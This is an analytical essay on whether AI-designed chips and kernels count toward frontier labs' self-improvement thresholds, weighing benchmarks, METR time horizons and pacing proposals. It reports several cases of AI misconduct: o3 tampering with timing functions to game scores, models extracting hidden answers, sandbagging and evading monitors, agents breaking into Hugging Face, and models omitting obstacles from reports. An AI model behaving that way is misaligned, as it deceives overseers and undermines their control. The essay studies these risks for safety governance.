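Rewriting RTL also suits a language model unusually well, because design software can check and score every attempt. Such work closely matches OpenAI's definition of an automated research intern, which Kahn reports is a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction". A mid-career research engineer has to do more, and may, for example, have to work out why a training run is slowly going wrong when no program can determine the right result. The AMD work is good evidence that a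 model can improve difficult code when it gets reliable feedback, but it is little evidence of how well a model could do the rest of a research engineer's job.

Even if OpenAI counted its chip engineers as researchers, a large effect on them alone would probably not be enough to reach the High threshold. Suppose the company had 900 researchers and 100 chip engineers. Giving all 1,000 an assistant that raised each person's output by half would add as much output as 500 more people. A model that made the chip engineers 2.4 times as productive and helped nobody else would add only as much as 140 more people.

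### Critical: how much faster would the hardware have to be?

Chip design has little to do with the leading indicator for the Critical threshold, a superhuman research-scientist agent. A model could design circuits better than any human and still be poor at deciding which experiment to run.

Hardware work fits more clearly under the lagging indicator, which measures the elapsed time in which a model causes a generational improvement. OpenAI doesn't restrict how the model saves that time. On a literal reading, the saving would count if a model designed a chip that let OpenAI finish the next generation of models sooner.

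OpenAI's example of four weeks at five times the 2024 pace implies a baseline of 20 weeks. Suppose a share *s* of those 20 weeks depends on computing power, and new chips make that part *k* times as fast. The new time is

time = 20 weeks × [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

If computing power limits all of the work, chips have to become five times as fast to cut the time to four weeks. If it limits only part of the work, chips have to improve more, because better hardware doesn't shorten the time people spend planning experiments and discussing results.

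| Share of the work that computing power limits | Time if all chips do 14% more | Chip speed-up needed for four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.5 weeks | 5 times |
| 90% | 17.8 weeks | 9 times |
| 85% | 17.9 weeks | 17 times |
| 80% | 18.0 weeks | No speed-up is enough |

In the last row, the other work takes four weeks by itself, so even infinitely fast chips would only approach the Critical pace.

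AMD's best result on any block was a 14% gain. If every chip OpenAI uses became 14% faster, a far too generous assumption, a generation would be at most two and a half weeks shorter. Multiplying throughput by five would take thirteen such gains in a row, each across all the chips. Even if the models were credited with all of Jalapeño's advantage in work per watt, up to 1.9 times, a generation would still take 10.5 weeks, and the AI-designed circuits account for only a small part of that advantage.

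The 20-week baseline is hard to match with public dates. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025. The gap from the o1 preview is 14 weeks to o3's announcement or 31 weeks to its release. One fifth of the 2024 time could therefore be from just under three weeks to just over six, depending on what OpenAI counts as the beginning and end of a generation. The chips would have to become at least five times as fast in either case, because the threshold is a ratio.

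### How much of a speed-up did the model cause?

OpenAI's lagging indicator requires the model to be "causing" the improvement, which should exclude progress that comes from spending more money. OpenAI's computing capacity grew more than ninefold from 2023 to 2025, mostly because the company obtained more chips from others. In an interview with Axios, Ho named Nvidia and AMD alongside Jalapeño as parts of the supply OpenAI would need. If the next generation of models arrives sooner, it will be partly because of purchases unrelated to self-improvement.

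Elapsed time also includes delays. Constantin reported that after one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs. Suppose a model could produce a new generation in four weeks, but OpenAI voluntarily paused for two. The generation would take six weeks, or 3.3 times the 2024 pace, and the model would miss the lagging indicator even though its abilities were unchanged. OpenAI would have to subtract the effect of added computing power and add back the effect of its own safety measures.

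Separating the routes to faster research is harder still when they depend on one another, as Jalapeño and its AI-written kernels do. The following numbers are invented, but they show what this does to the accounting:

| | Old kernels | New kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| New chip | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The new chip and new kernels together raise throughput by 0.8. If the company introduces the kernels first, they appear to contribute 0.1 and the chip 0.7. If it introduces the chip first, the chip appears to contribute 0.2 and the kernels 0.6. Averaging over the two orders, a reasonable convention that economists call the Shapley value, gives 0.45 for the chip and 0.35 for the kernels. But OpenAI's framework doesn't include this or any other rule for dividing the gain.

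Even an agreed split between chips and kernels wouldn't show how much the model contributed to each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the amount of time the models saved on Jalapeño "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. His remark suggests a large effect but doesn't measure it, and Broadcom's expertise and OpenAI's heavy spending also helped. AMD describes its joint work with OpenAI as "full-stack co-design" that covers compilers, kernel languages and agents for writing GPU code as well as the chips, so the contributions will probably become harder to separate.

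A controlled comparison would help. AMD could give similar blocks to two teams of the same size and let only one team use the models. This is much harder for research as a whole, because OpenAI has only one research organisation and can't easily run it without AI for a year. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have to rely on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group could consider the chip results among that evidence even on the narrow reading. But two careful people could disagree about whether the model had caused most of a fivefold acceleration, and therefore about whether OpenAI had to halt development.

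### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind count

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, which has little to do with chip design. It reached the upper one if it could cause a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. Anthropic's test was whether the effective training compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase in one year.

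Anthropic didn't name hardware in either threshold, but hardware would have counted towards the upper one, because effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms. A chip that performs 14% more training computation raises effective compute by 14%. At 35-fold growth a year, that equals about two weeks of growth, whereas the threshold required an extra year's growth. The measure shares OpenAI's attribution problem, since effective compute also grows when a company buys more chips. Anthropic has revised the policy since 2025, and its current threshold may differ. The question could soon matter more to Anthropic, which confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking into designing its own chips, Axios reported.

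*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says Google DeepMind's thresholds are about models that could speed up AI research and development "to potentially destabilizing levels". The announcement doesn't mention hardware, even in the part added in April 2026 for version 3.1, and neither did the 2025 thresholds. A model reached the lower threshold if people had used it to accelerate AI development so much that progress was substantially faster than in the past. It reached the upper threshold if it could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

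Google DeepMind's lower threshold is easier to apply to chip design than OpenAI's High, because "AI development" is broader than "AI research" and the test doesn't depend on helping every researcher. Google also trains Gemini on its own TPUs, and its AI systems have helped design their layout and, in one small case, an arithmetic circuit. A better TPU can therefore speed up the training of the next Gemini model, whereas Jalapeño can't speed up OpenAI's pretraining. But Google's threshold still requires a substantial acceleration of AI progress overall, and removing a few unnecessary bits from one circuit falls far short of that.

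Smaller effects may fall under the Tracked Capability Levels that Google DeepMind introduced with version 3.1. Flynn and colleagues describe these levels, which apply in "certain domains", as a way to notice less extreme risks sooner. If AI research is one of those domains, Google DeepMind could record a modest gain from AI-designed hardware well before a model reached the main threshold. OpenAI has had no intermediate level of this kind since it dropped the Low and Medium levels in 2025.

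## Have OpenAI's models reached the self-improvement thresholds?

OpenAI judges that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached the High threshold for self-improvement and that no released model has reached Critical. It published this rating in the GPT-6.2 system card the day before the chip announcement.

| Model | System card | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Below High |
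| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High |

OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that its Safety Advisory Group had found the model below High in all three Tracked Categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol, Terra and Luna as High in biology and cybersecurity but not in self-improvement. In the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra "the first model we are deploying externally" that meets the High threshold for self-improvement. This implies that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did not meet it.

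The word "externally" leaves open whether a model OpenAI used only in-house reached the High threshold earlier. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter, had expected the High rating and gave OpenAI credit for admitting it.

### What the tests ask of a model

For GPT-5.2, in December 2025, OpenAI used four self-improvement tests:

- OpenAI PRs: the model gets an older version of OpenAI's code and a description of a change that an employee later made. It has to write the change itself, and hidden tests check the result.
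- MLE-Bench: the model enters past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, where it must train models of its own. Its results count against those of the human entrants.
- PaperBench: the model has to reproduce published AI research from scratch, without the original code.
- OPQA, short for OpenAI-Proof Q&A: the model has to diagnose a problem that once held up an OpenAI project for at least a day, such as a training run that went wrong.

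These tests cover a good part of a research engineer's job. But they don't directly measure a model's effect on all of OpenAI's researchers, which is what the High threshold concerns. When OpenAI introduced PaperBench in 2025, machine-learning PhDs scored 41% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 27%. Even a model that beat the PhDs might help researchers little if they rarely need to reproduce a paper.

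None of the four tests involves designing a chip. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI separates the tests it used to assess High capability from "additional informational assessments". None of the card's headings on self-improvement mentions chips or kernels. The card has sections for tests of both High and Critical capability in biology, but only for High in self-improvement.

OpenAI also has an internal benchmark for recursive self-improvement, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Post-training is the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. From a short prompt, Sol found training settings for Luna, selected the GPUs and ran the post-training script. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later clarified that Sol had not devised everything itself. OpenAI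 still rated Sol below High, so running an established training process on a smaller model was evidently not enough to reach that threshold.

### Cheating and holding back

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, did include kernel work in its test of o3. It asked the model to make a GPU operation run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, in some cases by altering the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short running time. METR scored successful cheating as zero, but a tester who missed it would have given the kernel an excellent score.

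METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR warned that the measured result depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating.

A model can also perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. This is not evidence that Astra held back in the self-improvement tests, but it makes a rating below a threshold less certain. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

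Cheating raises scores and sandbagging lowers them, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. Results from real work are therefore a useful check, because an engineer who uses a kernel that is meant to be faster soon notices if it isn't.

### From one hour to 27

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

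chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model does not necessarily work for that long.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It also reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

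The trend is more reliable than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, some of which are estimates because no person finished the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, and the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

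Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters more for the early part of METR's trend than for the recent part, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length above 30 minutes.

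### Shorter horizons in real research

OpenAI's data from its own research suggest a much shorter horizon. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. With a horizon of 27 hours and *b* set to 1 for illustration, METR's formula would give a 90% success rate on a three-hour task. A 46% success rate corresponds to a horizon of slightly under three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure.

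Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is even wider at the stricter standard of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. He estimates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He extrapolates by converting scores on a general benchmark index, which adds uncertainty, so the ratio of 33 is less certain than the 46%.

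METR and OpenAI also measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. A task inside OpenAI may depend on an undocumented decision, and the researcher who delegated it may reject a result that technically works. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and may have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved.

METR has begun to test work that is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing an evaluation is AI research, and it is similar to choosing an experiment. Rewriting a circuit is much closer to METR's checkable tasks, so the chip results provide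 little evidence about this weakness.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. Epoch studies AI trends and doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks are a better test of judgement than of engineering.

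RSI Bench, released on 2 December by the data company Scale AI, is closer to the work of an AI lab. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks in ten areas, from choosing training data to making inference more efficient. Each task comes with a working baseline and a best possible score. A model's result is the share of the gap that it closes:

share closed = (model's score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

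If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the model's version solves 74%, the model has closed 63/89, or 71%, of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 13 models but averaged only 29.7%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

That conclusion is reasonable, but 29.7% doesn't mean the model is 30% as good as a researcher, because the best possible score on some tasks is zero loss, or perfect prediction, which no human expert could reach either. Comparing the models is more informative. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated below High, closed 25 to 26% of the gap on this test, only about four points less than the model rated High.

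### Can a model that fails half the time be High?

OpenAI's High rating can be consistent with these results, even though failing half of all three-hour tasks would be unacceptable in a human engineer. The threshold concerns the effect on research, and agents work faster than an employee, and one researcher can run many at once.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes describing a three-hour task and checking the result. At a 46% success rate, an agent saves her an average of 63 minutes per task (46% of 180 minutes, minus the 20). A human assistant who always succeeds saves her 160 minutes per task, but can finish fewer than three in an eight-hour day. To save as much time with agents, she would have to delegate about seven tasks a day. That is plausible if she has many independent experiments to run, but much less so if she is working through one difficult problem.

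If the checking takes an hour instead of 20 minutes, the calculated saving falls to 23 minutes per task. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, so careful checking is more necessary. The High rating is therefore believable but not obvious, and it could be true for some OpenAI teams well before others.

### How far away is Critical?

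None of the outside tests suggests that any of OpenAI's models is a superhuman research scientist, which is the leading indicator for the Critical threshold. The lagging indicator is model progress at five times the 2024 pace, which can be roughly checked using public release dates.

OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on 9 July, 3 September and 17 November 2026, at intervals of 8 weeks and just under 11 weeks. If each step were a full generational improvement and the models had caused all of the speed-up, progress would be 2.5 times as fast in the first step and 1.9 times as fast in the second, compared with the 20 weeks implied by OpenAI's example. Even against 31 weeks, the longest baseline that the public dates for o1 and o3 allow, the first step would be only 3.9 times as fast. Release dates are an imperfect guide, because companies develop several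 models at once and may hold one back, but there is no sign of a fivefold pace in OpenAI's public record.

METR's trend also shows far less than a fivefold acceleration. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, compared with 3.6 months now, so the pace has risen by about a tenth. A fivefold acceleration would mean a doubling every 24 days. However, the trend covers several companies' public models, so a recent jump inside one company would take time to show up in it.

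### The case against the Critical threshold

Critics of the framework object that the Critical threshold would take effect too late. They calculate that if "several months" means six, OpenAI would make about three years' worth of progress before the lagging indicator applied. Six months at five times the normal pace is 30 months' worth of progress, or two and a half years. The total reaches three years if the pace first takes two months to climb steadily from normal to fivefold, which adds another six months' worth.

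OpenAI's framework partly answers this objection, because High is meant as the early warning and GPT-6.2 Astra has now reached it. The critics think the leading indicator, a model that does research better than the best people, also comes too late, because such a model could already be speeding up the development of its successors.

Anthropic set a lower threshold in its July 2026 policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from more computing power. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic, thinks the study shows that the company has already crossed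 it. The same doubling would not by itself amount to Critical under OpenAI's framework.

Critics also object that nobody can measure what the Critical threshold describes, since OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor a superhuman research scientist. They note that even the best-studied trend, the efficiency of pretraining algorithms, is uncertain. Epoch estimates that the computing power needed for a given result halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months. The critics suggest that a fivefold acceleration might be undetectable given that uncertainty.

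Their own numbers don't quite support this objection. The interval spans a factor of about three, with a middle of around eight months. At five times that pace, the halving time would be 1.6 months, well outside the interval. The objection is stronger over a short period, because Epoch's range rests on years of data and a few months would give a much less precise estimate. Recent progress also owes a lot to reinforcement learning and other post-training methods, which are harder to measure.

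OpenAI may already have a candidate for the missing measure of a model generation. Its November report on research acceleration lists, among the outputs of its research, OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. If OpenAI fixed in advance how many points make a generation, outsiders could follow the calculation.

### A limit of two months

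The critics propose a simpler rule: OpenAI would halt development when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon has passed two months. They chose two months because a good researcher needs about that long to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Assuming the time horizon doubles every three and a half months, they expected it to reach the limit in roughly two years.

The latest figures bring it closer. Two months of full-time work is about 334 hours, since METR counts working time. Reaching that from 27 hours takes log₂(334/27) = 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months at METR's current rate, which means the end of 2027. If the 27 hours is off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated, it could take anywhere from 9 to 17 months.

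A published number would make it harder for OpenAI to argue its way past the limit. But the November results expose a weakness in the proposal. A model could exceed a two-month horizon on software tasks with checkable answers and still be unable to choose a worthwhile research question, which is a large part of writing a good paper. OpenAI would then have to stop for a model that couldn't automate research. The limit could also miss a model with a shorter horizon that could automate research if many copies divided the work.

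Tasks that long also take a lot of work to calibrate. With 20 tasks and three human attempts at each, METR would need about 20,000 hours of skilled work, or ten years of one person working full time. Models might pass the limit before the tests were ready.

### Who checks OpenAI's rating?

The critics' remaining complaint is that OpenAI judges its own models while having a commercial interest in developing them further. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, including the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies, but none for self-improvement.

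METR, an outside evaluator, has also tested OpenAI's models for abilities related to self-improvement. In 2025 it spent 15 days on early versions of o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI shared some of its internal test results to help. In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's unedited reasoning, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. OpenAI itself decided whether the models had reached the threshold.

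OpenAI had the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, test GPT-6 Astra's alignment. The UK institute also tested how well people can monitor the model. No outside evaluator appears in the GPT-6.2 card's headings on self-improvement.

METR's study of Anthropic is the closest example of what the critics want. METR's researchers spent months inside the company investigating how much AI was speeding up its work, which is what OpenAI's lagging indicator depends on. They estimated the speed-up might be about twofold. The public version is heavily redacted, so readers must trust METR on much of the evidence, but they no longer have to rely on Anthropic alone.

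## What happens when a threshold is reached?

The Preparedness Framework's strictest rule requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI hasn't rated any released model Critical in self-improvement. The only example so far of the rule in practice is GPT-6 Astra, which reached Critical in cybersecurity in the summer of 2026.

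### How OpenAI handled Astra

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| From July | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads were still on hold |
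| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached its first conclusion only the night before, after a few days of test results. Further tests removed the doubt when Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

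The framework requires a "halt", but OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules and continued the others. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) accordingly described a slowdown. The rule's wording allows this, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced its stricter rules at the same time as its suspicion. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, which better describes the condition for resuming the paused work.

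It is also unclear how much of the delay the threshold caused. The two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. On 18 August, OpenAI attributed the wider slowdown to both the break-in and the Astra results. Without the break-in, the same results might have led to a shorter pause.

OpenAI added protections against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged these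 limits would block some legitimate security work.

To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI isolated the environments in which Astra runs, encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored its tool use and required an alignment test before employees could use it. OpenAI also built tests based on the Hugging Face case. These gave a model very hard tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to attack the systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

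OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks and evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI calls alignment its primary protection and monitoring an additional layer, so the decision to release Astra relied heavily on Astra being unlikely to attempt sabotage, even though it could sometimes evade the monitors.

Because of the threshold, OpenAI disclosed its suspicion within a day and accepted serious delays to its research. The Next Web doubted in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that the pause would last under commercial pressure. The pause was short, with Astra on sale 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough, and it published that decision only two days before the release.

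### When the danger is the company's own research

Much of OpenAI's response to Astra consisted of keeping the model away from targets and preventing attackers from getting access to it. Those measures would help less with self-improvement, where the risky use is OpenAI's own researchers giving the model research to do, which OpenAI wants. Refusals and limits on customer access wouldn't affect that use. Isolation and monitoring would help against a model that sabotages its successors, but the framework also warns that new capabilities could arrive faster than OpenAI can examine them. This could happen even if nobody misused the model and it did everything its developers asked.

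A Critical standard for self-improvement would therefore need to limit how much research the model does or how soon it starts, which Astra's safeguards didn't do. For example, OpenAI could cap the computing power for automated research, or keep each new model out of that research until the company has finished testing it. The August pause is a partial precedent, because OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research when it moved paused work into its more secure environments. In a self-improvement halt, it could let a model work on safety while other research waited, although the two are hard to separate. Learning from human feedback, for instance, began as an alignment method and also made the first AI assistants useful.

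Timing would be a bigger problem than it was with Astra. OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed rating. At the Critical pace, a model generation takes four weeks, so the model under investigation could help produce most of its successor before OpenAI had finished. Delaying its release wouldn't prevent this, because OpenAI's researchers would already be using it. An effective halt would have to begin on suspicion, as some of the August pauses did. OpenAI also writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

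OpenAI would also lose more from a halt. It could withhold Astra's hacking abilities from most customers and still sell the rest of the model. But if it stopped using a model for research, its research would slow down while a competitor with a similar model carried on.

### The clause on marginal risk

Section 4.3 of the framework, on marginal risk, lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements in a capability area if a competitor proceeds there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, it announces the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's. It must also share information to support the claim that its safeguards are stronger.

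OpenAI reasons that another developer's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If anyone can download a model that helps with making a biological weapon, an attacker whom ChatGPT refuses will use that model instead. Strict refusals at OpenAI would then stop few attackers and still hinder legitimate biologists.

This reasoning works much less well for self-improvement, because the risks at two companies add up. Suppose, for illustration, that automated research at one company has a 5% chance of ending in a loss of control. If a second company independently runs the same risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. OpenAI can still prevent about half of that total risk by being cautious, even if the other company is reckless. So OpenAI should rarely be able to show that lowering its safeguards leaves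 the overall risk about the same. It would also struggle to confirm what a competitor's models do inside the company, because companies keep that research secret.

OpenAI could answer that it needs strong models to defend against a competitor's dangerous ones. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, calls this the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. If the argument is right, relaxing the safeguards might lower the overall risk. But a company that has fallen behind would find it persuasive even if it were wrong, and under the framework OpenAI itself makes the assessment.

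OpenAI included the rule that it must stay more protective than its competitor to prevent "a race to the bottom on safety". Another objection is that this rule makes the competitor the standard of comparison. If every company adopted the rule, a single careless company could allow all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

OpenAI did not rely on the clause for Astra because it argued that its safeguards were sufficient on their own. Anthropic, however, has already acted on reasoning like that behind the clause. According to The Next Web, in February 2026 it withdrew a pledge to pause in similar circumstances, arguing that the world becomes less safe if one lab stops while others race.

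### Chips that other companies can buy

The framework's safeguards apply to OpenAI's models and how OpenAI deploys them, but not to what a model has already produced. If OpenAI halted a model, the circuits that its models improved for AMD would stay in AMD's design files, and AMD could still manufacture and sell them.

AMD can sell those GPUs to any customer that export controls allow, including OpenAI competitors such as Meta and Microsoft, which have both bought earlier AMD GPUs for AI. A better AMD chip therefore speeds up research at several companies, some of which may have weaker safeguards than OpenAI. OpenAI decides who uses its Jalapeño chips, however, so during a halt it could reserve them for customers or for safety research.

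The planned chip-design model GPT-Synopsys could spread such gains further. The framework might restrict who can use the model, but the chips its users design would be ordinary commercial products.

The gains so far are small. Even if AMD's best result of 14% applied to a whole chip, it would equal only about a month of growth in computing power. Gains would have to be much larger for chip sales to undermine a halt at OpenAI. Still, a rule that restricts one company's models can't control the pace of AI research elsewhere, which is one reason people at the leading companies have begun to ask for common rules.

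### What Pachocki proposes

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the section "Pacing RSI", he writes that AI "will improve the computational substrate itself" as part of automated research, so he treats better hardware as one component of self-improvement. This is closer to the broad reading of OpenAI's definition than to the narrow one, but the essay doesn't change the framework.

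Pachocki also says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. But he doesn't think that greatly accelerating this research is the right choice for the field as a whole, and he says no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He wants commitments such as the Preparedness Framework to become "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime.

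In November he suggested a specific kind of limit. As Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains, it would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The logarithm of perplexity is

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. Better predictions give a lower value. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of roughly one half on average. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's reasoning.

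This kind of limit would cover AI-designed chips without anyone having to decide whether chip design is AI research. A company with better chips would reach the limit sooner but would have to stop at the same point. The limit would apply whether people or models made the improvements, so no one would have to work out which did.

The difficulty is comparing companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln *p*ᵢ is 700 for both. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.56, and only the second appears to have crossed the limit. Measuring per character would solve this problem, but developers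 would also have to agree on a test text that none of the models had seen in training.

### Amodei's speed limit

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement and require safety to keep up with capability.

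The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a much more capable model. During that time, the company couldn't use the model to improve the capabilities of future models. Unlike the Critical threshold, this rule wouldn't require measuring how fast research is going, but someone would still have to decide which models it covers.

Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from "mundane and unremarkable activities", such as using AI to make mathematical operations on Anthropic's chips more efficient, to models building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He doesn't say where designing the chips themselves would fall. A waiting period would hardly slow chip design. Even an extra 90 days would lengthen Jalapeño's 22-month path to deployment by only 13%, and engineers could keep using the previous model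 while they waited. A waiting period would have much more effect on kernels and training code, which a company can use within days.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future ones. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic can still use a new model for safety research during the 14 days, and that it is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work.

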